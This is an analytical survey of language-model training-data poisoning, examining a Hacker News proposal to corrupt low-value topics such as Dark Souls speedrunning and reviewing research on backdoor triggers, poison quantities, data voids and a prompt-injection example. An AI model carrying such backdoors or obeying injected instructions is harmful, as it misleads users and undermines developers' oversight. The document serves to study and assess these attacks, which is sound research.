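# Data poisoning of training corpora: low-value topics, incentives to repair, and public trust

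## Training-data poisoning and the argument for aiming it at unimportant topics

Data poisoning is the practice of deliberately placing material in an AI model's training data to change what the model learns. Security researchers have studied it in image classifiers and other systems. In a 2017 demonstration, an attacker added digital stickers to stop signs in the training pictures, which made the system misclassify signs that carried them. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) counts this as the first such demonstration on a deep neural network. The text used to train chatbots can also be poisoned, and some people who dislike AI have taken this up as a form of protest.

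In April 2026, commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, discussed a version of the protest aimed at subjects that hardly matter to AI companies. Between them, they argued that a company will not spend money fixing answers about an old video game, so the errors will stay, players will run into them, and trust in AI will fall. They were commenting on a link that speckx (2026) posted as *AI Resistance*.

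### How a language model gets its knowledge

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and its rivals, generates text by repeatedly predicting which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. In training, a separate program feeds the model passages, compares each prediction with the word that actually followed, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, up to trillions of them, that determine how it computes) to make that word slightly more likely. The model learns facts the same way. If many passages continue "the capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", the model becomes more likely to predict "Canberra". This basic procedure does not check whether a passage is true, and the finished model contains no file of web pages from which an engineer could delete a bad one.

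Most of the passages come from the public web, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes. Programs called crawlers collect the text by following links and copying the pages they reach. The developer then filters out duplicates, spam and poor-quality pages, and the rest becomes the training corpus. A planted page has no effect if the crawler misses it or the filter removes it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, criticise earlier research for ignoring the filtering step and relying largely on established sources such as Wikipedia. They looked instead at public comment sections, where a stranger can add text to somebody else's page, and built a method for estimating whether such text survives crawling and filtering.

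Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest, uses the whole training corpus and gives the model its command of language and most of its factual knowledge. Post-training then uses smaller, selected data, such as sample conversations and people's ratings of answers, to shape how the model responds to questions. Outsiders can reach pretraining much more easily, because anyone can publish a web page that may end up in the corpus. Attacks on post-training, as *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out, assume access to a part of the process that ordinary web users do not have. However, developers often gather post-training data from outside contractors, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* raises the possibility that adversaries infiltrate them. Even so, a hobbyist attacker is mostly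 limited to pretraining.

Many chatbots also use retrieval, meaning they look up documents, often by web search, while answering a question. The model receives the retrieved text along with the user's question and writes its answer from both, without any change to its parameters. A chatbot can therefore repeat a false claim that appeared online this morning, even if its model finished training months ago.

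### Degradation, backdoors and topic poisoning

Fendley and colleagues reserve "data poisoning" for attacks that alter only the training data and leave the victim to run the training. They call it "model poisoning" when the attacker tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished bad model. Web users can attempt only data poisoning, and they may have quite different goals.

Some attackers want to make the model worse at everything. The standard example in research on classifiers is label flipping, in which the attacker replaces correct labels in the training set with wrong ones. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as an attack on overall performance. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to fill the web with nonsense or broken code and hope that crawlers collect enough of it.

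Some attackers want a backdoor, a behaviour they teach the model to show only when the input contains a particular trigger. Early attacks on language models used odd strings such as "cf" as triggers. The attacker in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* needs the model to keep its usual behaviour and abilities when the trigger is absent, so that nobody notices the backdoor.

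Topic poisoning, the aim that matters for the Hacker News argument, is an attempt to make a model wrong about one subject for anyone who asks. The notation of Fendley and colleagues shows how it differs from a backdoor. Let the training set consist of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is an input and *y* is the output the model should learn to give. The attacker picks a subset of the pairs, the poison set, and changes each one to (*T*(*x*), *L*(*y*)), where the trigger function *T* acts on the input and the label-changing function *L* acts on the output. In a backdoor, *T* inserts something like "cf". In topic poisoning, the poison set is everything on the chosen subject and *T*(*x*) = *x*, which Fendley and colleagues call an identity trigger. The attacker then expects the bad behaviour on any ordinary question about the subject. The notation fits web poisoning only loosely, because a web user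 can seldom rewrite other people's pages, so the false version has to compete with true text that stays online.

There is experimental evidence that a model can go wrong in this selective way. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) continued the pretraining of existing language models on plausible misinformation, much as a developer might update a model with newer text. The training overwrote specific facts without lowering the models' overall performance. However, the falsehoods also affected answers to prompts outside the poisoned set and damaged commonsense reasoning. This spillover is a problem for anyone counting on a developer's indifference, because a company with no interest in video games may still care about commonsense reasoning.

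Topic poisoning intended to make the public distrust AI works only if users notice the resulting errors, whereas a backdoor attacker would consider that discovery a failure. The planted pages must still look genuine to get past the developer's filters.

### Other ways to get the same wrong answer

Suppose a player asks a chatbot for the fastest route through *Dark Souls*, a 2011 action game that hobbyists called speedrunners race to finish. The chatbot recommends a shortcut that does not exist. Topic poisoning would explain this if speedrunners had spread the fake shortcut across many pages before training and the model had learned it from them, but there are at least four other possible explanations.

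- Retrieval manipulation: somebody posted the fake shortcut last night, and the chatbot found the page by web search. Nobody touched the model's training.
- Prompt injection: a page that the chatbot opened contains a hidden line instructing any AI to recommend the fake shortcut, and the model followed the line as if the player had typed it. The attacker supplied a command, where a poisoner supplies something to learn.
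- Hallucination: no page anywhere mentions the shortcut. The model put together a plausible answer of its own.
- Honest error: the author of a popular guide misremembered the route, and the model learned the mistake. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) makes the same distinction between training data that is "naturally bad" and data that someone has "purposefully poisoned".

Retrieval manipulation is the one people most often mistake for poisoning, partly because researchers use the word for both. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, classes an attack on a retrieval database under poisoning and backdoors, while noting that the attack involves no training. The same confusion arose in speckx's thread, where one participant cited "bixonimania", a disease that a researcher had made up. The researcher described it in two blog posts and two fake preprints,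 and several chatbots then presented it as real. Another participant, Legend2440, objected that the chatbots had repeated it too soon to have learned it in training. Legend2440 estimated that developers retrain their models only every six to twelve months, so the chatbots had almost certainly found the disease by searching the web.

How long the error lasts depends on its cause. Taking down a fake page may be enough to end retrieval manipulation. A falsehood in the model's parameters remains after the page is gone, until the developer repairs it. Repair here means any step that stops the model from giving the learned false answer, from retraining to a correction at answer time. The player with the bad shortcut cannot tell these cases apart and may blame AI equally for all of them, so a poisoner who wants to lower trust is adding to existing ordinary errors.

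### The Hacker News argument

The blog post under discussion, the opening of which appears on bubbles.town, praised several efforts, including a Reddit community that feeds junk to web crawlers. Several participants in the thread doubted that any such effort could succeed for long, since developers would adapt. On 20 April a commenter named kibwen replied that what mattered was "whether the system is incentivized to change", not whether developers were able to adapt. On this view, poisoners could work openly and still succeed if fixing the damage cost developers more than the fix was worth. kibwen gave the example of *Dark Souls* speedrunning, arguing that no business needs a model to be right about it.

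The next day ferguess_k recommended topics that interest teenagers and are useless to corporations, such as comics, films, anime and games. ferguess_k assumed that most AI revenue would soon come from business customers, so companies would have little reason to fix errors on these topics. Young people would encounter the errors and come to distrust AI in general.

The argument has four premises:

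1. A topic can be corrupted cheaply.
2. Developers will not repair what earns them nothing.
3. Users will see the errors, in the sense of recognising wrong answers as wrong.
4. Seeing the errors lowers trust in AI generally, where trust means a person's stated belief that a system's answers are reliable.

No commenter lays out all four. ferguess_k comes closest but leaves the third unstated, and kibwen doesn't mention trust. Neither reports a test, and kibwen qualifies the proposal with "if it works". The comments are useful as a statement of the idea, but they aren't evidence that it is true.

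Commenters in the thread disagreed about how hard poisoning would be. runarberg thought it should be "extremely easy on niche subjects", because a model with trillions of parameters would overfit, that is, reproduce the errors in its data along with the real patterns. Legend2440 replied that very large models generalise well despite their size, a finding known as double descent, but conceded that even a model that does not overfit can repeat false information from its training data. alyxya expected models to learn the majority view and pass over isolated misinformation. That is a fair point about well-covered subjects, but on a subject with only a handful of pages, a few determined people may be able to write the majority view themselves. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* observes that they can use language models to produce large amounts of text with little effort. ferguess_k, though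 enthusiastic, admitted that companies could fall back for a while on reliable sources from before large-scale poisoning began.

The thread's best support for the argument about developers' incentives is a comparison with spam. The commenter lepus recalled that companies such as Google once invested heavily in filtering email but, in lepus's view, have since lost much of the motivation. Protection against poisoning might decay in the same way. For now, though, lepus thought developers had the advantage and expected poisoners to cause only temporary setbacks.

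The premise about visible errors is the weakest as it stands. People mostly ask a chatbot about things they do not know, and a newcomer to *Dark Souls* cannot recognise a false route until it fails in play. An expert would recognise it at once but has less reason to ask. The argument therefore needs topics on which people discover the errors after asking, or on which experts ask anyway and tell others. Teenagers quizzing a chatbot about a series they know by heart might qualify. ferguess_k also does not explain why errors about anime would make a teenager distrust AI "in general" rather than conclude only that chatbots are bad at anime.

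### Two objections and a second aim

The thread's main critic, vidarh, raised an objection that applies to any poisoning method its users make public. If someone releases a tool that poisons text, a developer can run it on clean documents to produce as many poisoned examples as needed. The developer can use these examples to train a detector, which can then either remove poisoned documents from the training corpus or help to train a model that resists them. The detector can mistakenly remove some clean text, as long as it does not remove too much. vidarh compared this to the halting problem, a classic result about the limits of computation. Several readers rejected the comparison, but the practical argument does not depend on it.

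One reader, lxgr, replied that detectors cannot learn to recognize some transformations. For example, nobody can train a model to judge whether a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text, belongs to a given text. vidarh accepted this as an edge case but maintained that poison must differ noticeably from clean text to have any effect. That seems right for garbled text or strange trigger strings. It is much less convincing for topic poisoning, where a false sentence about a shortcut can have the same vocabulary, grammar and tone as a true one. To catch it, a detector would need an independent source of truth about *Dark Souls* or some trace of the campaign, such as many near-identical pages.

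vidarh also argued that a usable poison must leave human readers unharmed, which narrows the attacker's options. Plain falsehoods do not meet that condition. A fake route on a public forum misleads the beginner who reads it there as well as the one who asks a chatbot, so a community that poisons its own subject pays part of the price.

kibwen's answer to the detector was, again, that developers would not bother. This works if each topic needs its own repair. It works less well if one general filter, which a company builds to protect its answers on medicine or programming, also removes fake gaming pages at no extra cost. Whether detectors do catch false material of this kind is a question for experiments on filtering.

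The other objection, from vidarh, is that if poisoners corrupt only what "nobody" cares about, "the poisoning also won't matter". gwern, commenting elsewhere in the thread, took a similar view of niche falsehoods in general, arguing that the world's writings have always been full of errors on obscure subjects and that these are noise. The objection assumes that developers and users care about the same topics. A subject can earn a company nothing and still matter to the teenagers who spend their evenings on it. The poisoner has to find topics that matter enough to users to affect their opinion of AI but bring in so little revenue that the developer leaves them alone. Neither side of the exchange tried to estimate how many such topics exist.

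kibwen replied to vidarh differently, by proposing a second aim. If asking chatbots becomes the main way in which uninformed people look things up, those with obscure knowledge could deny it to anyone who asks only chatbots. This would be "an effective filter for small communities". Speedrunners would go on sharing real routes among themselves, while outsiders who never troubled to join them got false ones.

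Like the first plan, this second one depends on corruption being easy and on the developer's neglect, but it doesn't benefit from lost trust. It requires people to keep acting on a chatbot's answers, whatever they may say about it. It also works best when the errors go unnoticed, because an outsider who spots the fake shortcut will look for the community's own guides, which the filter was supposed to prevent.

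## What makes a topic low-value

A topic can be "low-value" in at least five different ways, and not all of them help the poisoner. The commenters kibwen and ferguess_k both assumed that AI companies would neglect the topics they suggested. Speedrunning *Dark Souls*, kibwen's example, is a small hobby, but anime and games, which ferguess_k recommended, have huge audiences.

- Few documents in the training corpus cover the topic. This makes corruption cheap, because planted pages have little true text to compete with.
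- Few users ask about it. This hurts the poisoner, who needs people to run into the errors.
- It brings the developer little revenue, which discourages repair.
- A wrong answer does little harm. This also discourages repair, since a developer may fix a dangerous error on an unprofitable topic to avoid lawsuits or bad press.
- Few people can tell a right answer from a wrong one. False pages then survive because nobody corrects them, but users don't notice the errors either.

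The ideal target would be a topic with few documents, little revenue and little potential for harm, but many people who ask about it and can check the answer. Such topics are hard to find because people who know a subject well and enjoy talking about it usually write about it too.

The table below tries the distinctions on some awkward cases. Its entries are rough judgements.

| Topic | Documents | Questions from users | Revenue for the developer | Harm from a wrong answer | People able to check |
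|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrunning one game | Few | Few | Almost none | Wasted time | Few experts, or anyone who tries the route |
| A popular anime series | Very many | Many | Little from one series, more from entertainment as a whole | Slight | Very many fans |
| A rare disease | Few | Few | Little from one disease, more from medicine as a whole | Possibly severe | Few specialists and some patients |
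| A small language | Few | Few | Little | Serious for speakers and learners | Almost only speakers |
| A local business | Very few | Few | Little | Lost custom or a wasted trip | The owner and anyone who visits |

Speedrunning fits kibwen's argument about incentives, but few people would see errors about it. Information about a rare disease is easy to corrupt, and the errors would harm patients. A false closing time for a local shop is easy to discover, but it harms the shopkeeper.

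The popular anime series is a poor choice for a different reason. It has the large, knowledgeable audience that ferguess_k wanted, but that audience has already filled the web with episode guides, reviews and fan encyclopedias. A false claim about the main character would have to compete with all of them.

### Data voids

Search engines had trouble with thinly covered topics before chatbots did. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) called search terms "data voids" when the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Golebiewski worked on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and boyd worked at Microsoft Research and the research institute Data & Society.

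Golebiewski and boyd give the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but most of the first page came from weather, property and directory sites that automatically generate a page for every town in the country. Bing had received very few searches for it in February 2018, and Golebiewski and boyd suspected that they had made those searches themselves. They argued that somebody could fairly easily get a new page about the town into the top results, though they did not report trying it.

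Information about the town is easy to corrupt because few people write about it, and few people write about it because few are interested. Golebiewski and boyd noted the same pattern in sport, where more people search for basketball than for underwater basket weaving, and more people publish pages about basketball too. A poisoner will therefore rarely find a topic that has little coverage but many users.

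Breaking news is one exception. In November 2017 a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town that few people had looked up. Within hours, users of Twitter and Reddit had linked the town and the gunman to "Antifa", a left-wing antifascist movement, and the false claim had reached the first page of search results. A newly released game might leave a similar gap for a few days, with thousands of players asking questions and hardly any guides to answer them. Such a gap would suit retrieval manipulation, which can work immediately, but it would be much less useful for topic poisoning, because players will probably have written the guides by the time a developer trains its next model.

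Manipulators can also create interest in a topic. Golebiewski and boyd described people who fill a void with their own pages and then send the public to it, for example by mentioning a phrase on talk radio or editing it into Wikipedia. White supremacists benefited in this way from the phrase "black on white crime", which few other people used on their websites. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that searching for it had changed his views. A poisoner could invent a name and fill the web with claims about it, but would have to persuade people to ask a chatbot about it.

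According to Golebiewski and boyd, removing the bad pages does not solve the problem because new ones can replace them. Somebody has to publish good pages instead. For *Dark Souls*, speedrunners are the best qualified to do that, but under kibwen's plan they would be doing the poisoning.

### What models know about obscure subjects

Researchers call rarely mentioned facts "long-tail knowledge", after the long, low end of a graph that ranks facts by how often they appear. Only a few subjects are famous enough to be at the high end. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing what models know back to their training text, groups the subjects in Wikipedia by the number of links to them, and the less-linked groups contain 99.7% of the subjects. Most topics with little coverage lack it because few people care about them.

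*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) examined how thin coverage in the training corpus affects a model's answers to trivia questions. The researchers identified the main subject of each question and of its answer, then counted the training documents that mentioned both. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents containing both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The counts are approximate because only about 60% of the 300 documents the researchers sampled and read contained relevant information.

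Kandpal and colleagues found that people who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that models don't do badly on these questions because they are inherently harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. The second version was much less accurate on questions that had many relevant documents in the original training data. Accuracy changed little on questions that had few, which both versions answered badly. This is good evidence that a model's accuracy on a question depends on the relevant documents in its training data.

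The experiment also suggests that a single fact can be thinly covered even when its topic is well covered. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the total number of documents about the subject did not correlate with accuracy. A model trained on thousands of pages about an anime series may therefore still not learn a minor character's birthday if only two of them mention it. A poisoner who wants both an audience and a data void would do better to corrupt such details than the main plot. However, few people will ask about any one detail, so the poisoner would have to corrupt many.

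Such gaps probably recur across different companies' models. Kandpal and colleagues compared how well five text collections covered the same trivia questions and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 would mean the questions ranked in the same order in each collection.

BLOOM is now several generations old, but the relationship still holds for newer models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 according to whether its details were correct and whether it was relevant. An automated service did the checking, and one of the researchers co-founded it, but its verdicts agreed with those of human reviewers 94.4% of the time. The scores of 16 models of known size roughly followed the formula

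quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

Here *P* is the number of parameters and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for its coverage in the training corpus. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Smith and colleagues fitted the constants α, β and γ to the data, estimating α at 1.48 and β at 0.46. A tenfold increase in model size therefore improves the score about as much as a 1,600-fold increase in the number of works. The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in scores.

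Larger models do much better, but even very large ones do poorly on some topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study whose size is public, scored 0.90 on climate change, the subject of about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, the subject of 32. The smallest models often repeated a template. Llama 3.2 1B produced nine references on political science, and eight were the same 1971 book with different dates. On a topic with few works, users may therefore see many errors even if nobody has poisoned the training data.

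Some of these errors occur even though the model has learned the right answer. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing name or date and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. They then asked about the fact without the passage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Without the passage, it could directly recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited. Letting it work through a question before answering raised those figures by 20.1 and 11.3 percentage points.

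*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts for which the sources give more than one account. The three strongest models failed to give any verified answer only 2.19% to 2.65% of the time, though they often left out some of the accounts.

This makes poisoning harder, because if the best models have already learned the true version of an obscure fact, a false version has to displace it or at least be recalled more easily. Wikipedia is an easy test, however, since a speedrunning trick that appears only in an old forum thread may be much more obscure than anything on its least-visited pages. These studies also did not involve planting false documents. They show that models know less about topics with little coverage, which is a reason to expect poisoning to be easier there, but they do not measure how much easier.

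Retrieval can cover some of the gaps. When Kandpal and colleagues added three paragraphs from a Wikipedia search to each question, GPT-Neo, an older family of models, improved most on rare facts. A chatbot that finds one good speedrunning guide may not need to have learned the route from training.

### What people ask chatbots about

People use chatbots for much more than work, which weakens the case for treating entertainment as a low-value topic. On ChatGPT's consumer plans, 73% of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Those figures exclude people who gave their age as under 18, so they leave out many of the teenagers ferguess_k had in mind.

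More recent data from outside the company also show mostly personal use. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations. In each country, 55% to 64% of conversations were personal, and coursework was about as common as work. The participants came from a website for small paid tasks, so office workers are probably underrepresented.

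It is harder to find out how much of this personal use concerns games, films or anime. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that OpenAI's category "Seeking Information" covers medical symptoms, celebrity trivia and legal questions. OpenAI's category for games and role play accounts for only 0.4% of consumer messages, but it comes under self-expression, so it probably consists mostly of people playing with the chatbot. A question about how to beat a boss in *Dark Souls* would more naturally count as a request for information or advice.

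Other classifications give entertainment a much larger share. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) sorted three public collections of chatbot conversations by topic. Arts and entertainment came up in 62.1% of conversations in WildChat, 43.0% in ShareGPT and 36.3% in LMSYS. These figures need some discounting because one conversation can fall under several topics. More than half of the conversations in each collection also asked the chatbot to generate content, so many users may have wanted a new story rather than facts about an existing one. The samples also skew towards technical users, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note, because the people in them chose to use an unusual website or to publish their chats.

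A smaller collection, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), has a category for media, fandom, games and hobbies, which is closer to ferguess_k's list. It contains 15.2% of the 969 queries, but that figure can't be taken as the share of all chatbot use. The researchers were studying social behaviour such as emotional disclosure and attachment to chatbots, and they expected their selection to favour casual conversation.

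None of these sources gives a reliable figure for questions about entertainment, but together they make it unlikely that the category is negligible. Usage does not necessarily bring revenue, because how much a developer earns from casual users depends on its business. Some questions about games are clearly commercial, though. *ChronoPlay* (2025), a method for building question-answering tests about games, drew on thousands of real questions from the player communities of three games. One of its six main categories concerns purchases, including whether a game is worth its price and where to buy it.

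ferguess_k's argument therefore runs into trouble with entertainment as a whole, which brings in a lot of users. kibwen's is safer because it concerns one tiny part of it. A company can have good reason to make its chatbot reliable about games in general and still never check a single speedrunning route.

### Small languages and the shortage of checkers

Wikipedia's small-language editions have suffered this kind of damage without deliberate poisoning. In 2020 a Reddit user revealed that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written thousands of articles for the Scots edition, many of them essentially in English with altered spelling. The teenager had been contributing for years, apparently in good faith. Kenneth Wehr, the administrator of the Greenlandic edition, concluded that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of it, some of them with machine translation.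 He asked for the edition to be closed, and Wikimedia's language committee agreed in 2025.

Both cases support the idea that a topic with little written about it is easy to corrupt. One enthusiastic teenager could shape a large part of Scots Wikipedia, and the mistakes lasted because few readers knew enough Scots to object. Neither case establishes how much language models learned from the articles, but Wikipedia is a common source of training text, and a small language may have little other text to outweigh it.

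The premise about visible errors is weaker. Somebody who asks a chatbot to translate a birthday greeting into Greenlandic usually cannot tell whether the result is nonsense. Most users may also never encounter the damage. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, further trained small Llama models on data that included toxic replies to prompts in African American Vernacular English. The models' answers became markedly more toxic when the prompt was in that dialect but changed comparatively little when it was in standard English, so a person who used only standard English would have had little reason to suspect anything. The researchers planted this dialect-triggered backdoor in post-training, not through the web.

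A campaign against AI that targeted Greenlandic because it lacks commercial value would mainly damage Greenlandic. Speakers of a small language would notice the errors and suffer most from them. Bad translations can also end up on new web pages, which the next model may then learn from.

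## How much false material it takes to corrupt a topic

The best-known figure for how many documents it takes to poison a language model is 250, which a small group of hobbyists could write. But that figure comes from experiments with a backdoor. A false claim about a game or a TV series has to compete with true text on the same subject, which a backdoor usually doesn't have to do.

### The 250-document result

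Researchers used to assume that a poisoner had to control a certain percentage of the training corpus, so larger models, which train on more text, would take more poison to corrupt. In October 2025 a team that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on about 260 billion tokens.

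The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, which made 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents. They trained three models for each combination, each with a different random seed, making 72 models in all.

The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. To check for this backdoor, the researchers measured perplexity, which is higher for text that is harder to predict. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

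The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used for the largest. The share fell by a factor of more than 20, but the attack worked about equally well.

In the team's other experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data. In one, they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they trained a chatbot further to make it comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones they needed.

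Further training on clean text alone slowly weakened the backdoor in the language-switching models. The rate depended on how the team had mixed the poison into the earlier training, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. They also did not test whether backdoors from pretraining would survive realistic post-training. In its own account of the research, Anthropic cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours.

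### Why a false claim is harder to plant

A rare trigger phrase appears almost nowhere except in the poisoned documents. Adding another 100 billion tokens of ordinary text gives the model almost no further examples of what normally follows the phrase, so the extra text does little to counteract the poison. This plausibly explains why the required number of poisoned documents stayed nearly constant.

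True documents can easily outnumber false ones on a subject that many people write about. Suppose a poisoner gets 50 false documents into the training corpus. If there are also 200 true documents on the topic, 20% of the documents on it are false. If there are 200,000 true documents, only 0.025% are false. The table shows how many false documents it would take to reach 20% in a few invented cases.

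| True documents on the topic | Share of the topic that 50 false documents make up | False documents needed for a 20% share |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20% | 50 |
| 2,000 | 2.4% | 500 |
| 200,000 | 0.025% | 50,000 |

The mathematics of training suggests why the share should matter. Imagine that *T* documents complete a sentence with the true answer, *F* documents complete the same sentence with a false one, and no other completion appears. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the false answer. Training tries to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

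loss = −*T* log(1 − *p*) − *F* log *p*

The loss is smallest when *p* = *F*/(*T* + *F*), which is the false share. With 50 false documents and 200 true ones, *p* is 0.2. A chatbot that picked words at random according to their probabilities would give the false answer about one time in five, while one that always picked the most likely word would never give it. In the backdoor's case, *T* is zero, so *p* is 1 however large the rest of the corpus is.

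Real training is more complicated than the formula. A model may need to encounter a claim many times before learning it, which is presumably why 100 documents failed even without competing documents. Documents also vary in wording, and a model can learn which kinds of pages tend to make a claim and which tend to contradict it. The formula is mainly useful as a reason to count the true documents on a topic as well as the false ones.

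It also suggests that inventing a claim is easier than contradicting an existing one. If a poisoner makes up a trick at a spot in *Dark Souls* that nobody has written about, no existing page contradicts it. True pages that recommend other routes still compete with the trick when a player asks for the fastest route. They compete much less when a player asks about that spot, though few players will ask about it.

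### False facts in pretraining

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted false claims that needed no trigger in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and set aside 0.1% of the training data for poison. They tested three backdoor attacks and also tried to change the models' answers to 50 factual comparisons and 50 product comparisons. The false facts included Napoleon being born before Julius Caesar and Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest.

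For each comparison, the researchers wrote 50 versions of the question. They used 40 in the poisoned documents and kept 10 for testing, so the models couldn't succeed just by recalling a question they had already seen. They then post-trained the models. An attack succeeded on a comparison if the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative.

At every size, the poisoned models preferred the planted answers more often than unpoisoned models did, and the effect survived post-training. This is the most direct evidence here that topic poisoning can work through pretraining. But the share of comparisons in which a model preferred the planted answer rose by at most about 25 percentage points, while the gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts.

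The amount of poison was also large. At 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, it came to 100 million tokens, nearly 240 times as much as the 250 documents in the later backdoor experiments. Divided among 100 comparisons, that is about a million tokens each. The paper's abstract mentions 0.001%, but Zhang and colleagues tested rates below 0.1% only for the gibberish backdoor. They did not look for the smallest amount that would change what a model says about a fact, so a million tokens may be much more than necessary.

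Two features of the experiment make its results hard to apply to a hobbyist's campaign. The poisoned documents were conversations in which a user asked the question and an assistant gave the false answer, much like the test. Ordinary forum posts and guides might have less effect on a chatbot's answers. Zhang and colleagues also chose mostly familiar subjects and did not compare them with obscure ones. The web contains a lot about Everest, but perhaps few sentences that compare it directly with Mont Blanc, so it is unclear how much accurate text competed with each falsehood.

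Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of a model's training data. Earlier research had estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data for the model family they used, so the altered text would be roughly 0.27% of the training data. Vandalism on that scale would take a group of gamers a huge amount of work, and they would have no reason to attempt it. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, 0.1% is a billion tokens, or almost 600,000 documents of the length used in the 250-document experiments. If those documents were all about one obscure game, they would outnumber the true ones many times over. A percentage of the whole corpus is therefore a poor guide to how much false material it takes to corrupt a small topic.

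Alber and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in medicine with less poison. Their *Nature Medicine* article simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, by adding false medical material generated by an AI. According to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann led the research, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medically harmful output. Clinicians judged how harmful the models' writing was without knowing which model had produced it. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, likewise concludes that a small amount of misinformation can make a model dangerous to patients.

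Standard medical tests did not detect the damage, so a developer who relies on them may think a poisoned model is fine. However, 0.001% is again a share of the whole training corpus, so we can't infer from it how many true documents the false ones had to outweigh on each medical topic.

Alber and colleagues also built a program to catch the errors. It compares the medical claims in a model's answer with a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease, and flags claims that the graph does not support. In a simulation, it flagged 91.9% of harmful items. This figure, called sensitivity, does not measure how often the program flags correct answers by mistake.

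The check doesn't require retraining the model and can run on ordinary consumer hardware, but it needs a reliable database. Medicine has one because doctors and researchers have spent years organising their knowledge. A fan encyclopedia might serve the same purpose for a popular anime series, but an obscure speedrunning route may have nothing comparable.

### What image generators reveal about competition

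The clearest measurements of how true and false material compete come from image generators, programs that learn from captioned pictures to produce a picture from a written description. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) studied these programs in *Nightshade*. They developed the tool of that name to help artists deter companies from training on their work without permission. It makes small changes to a picture that people hardly notice but that mislead a model trained on it.

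Shan and colleagues first counted the training images for each concept in LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used collection of 600 million captioned images. More than 92% of the concepts they examined each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of the captions, or 240,000. The word "anime" appeared in 0.027%, or about 160,000. An attacker who wants to corrupt one concept therefore has to overcome only the images of that concept and of closely related concepts.

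Before using Nightshade, the researchers tried simply mislabelling pictures, for example by giving pictures of cats captions about dogs. They trained a model from scratch on a million images, including an average of 2,260 ordinary ones for each concept under attack. Adding 500 mislabelled images made the model produce the wrong thing 82% of the time, according to human judges, and adding 1,000 raised this to 98%.

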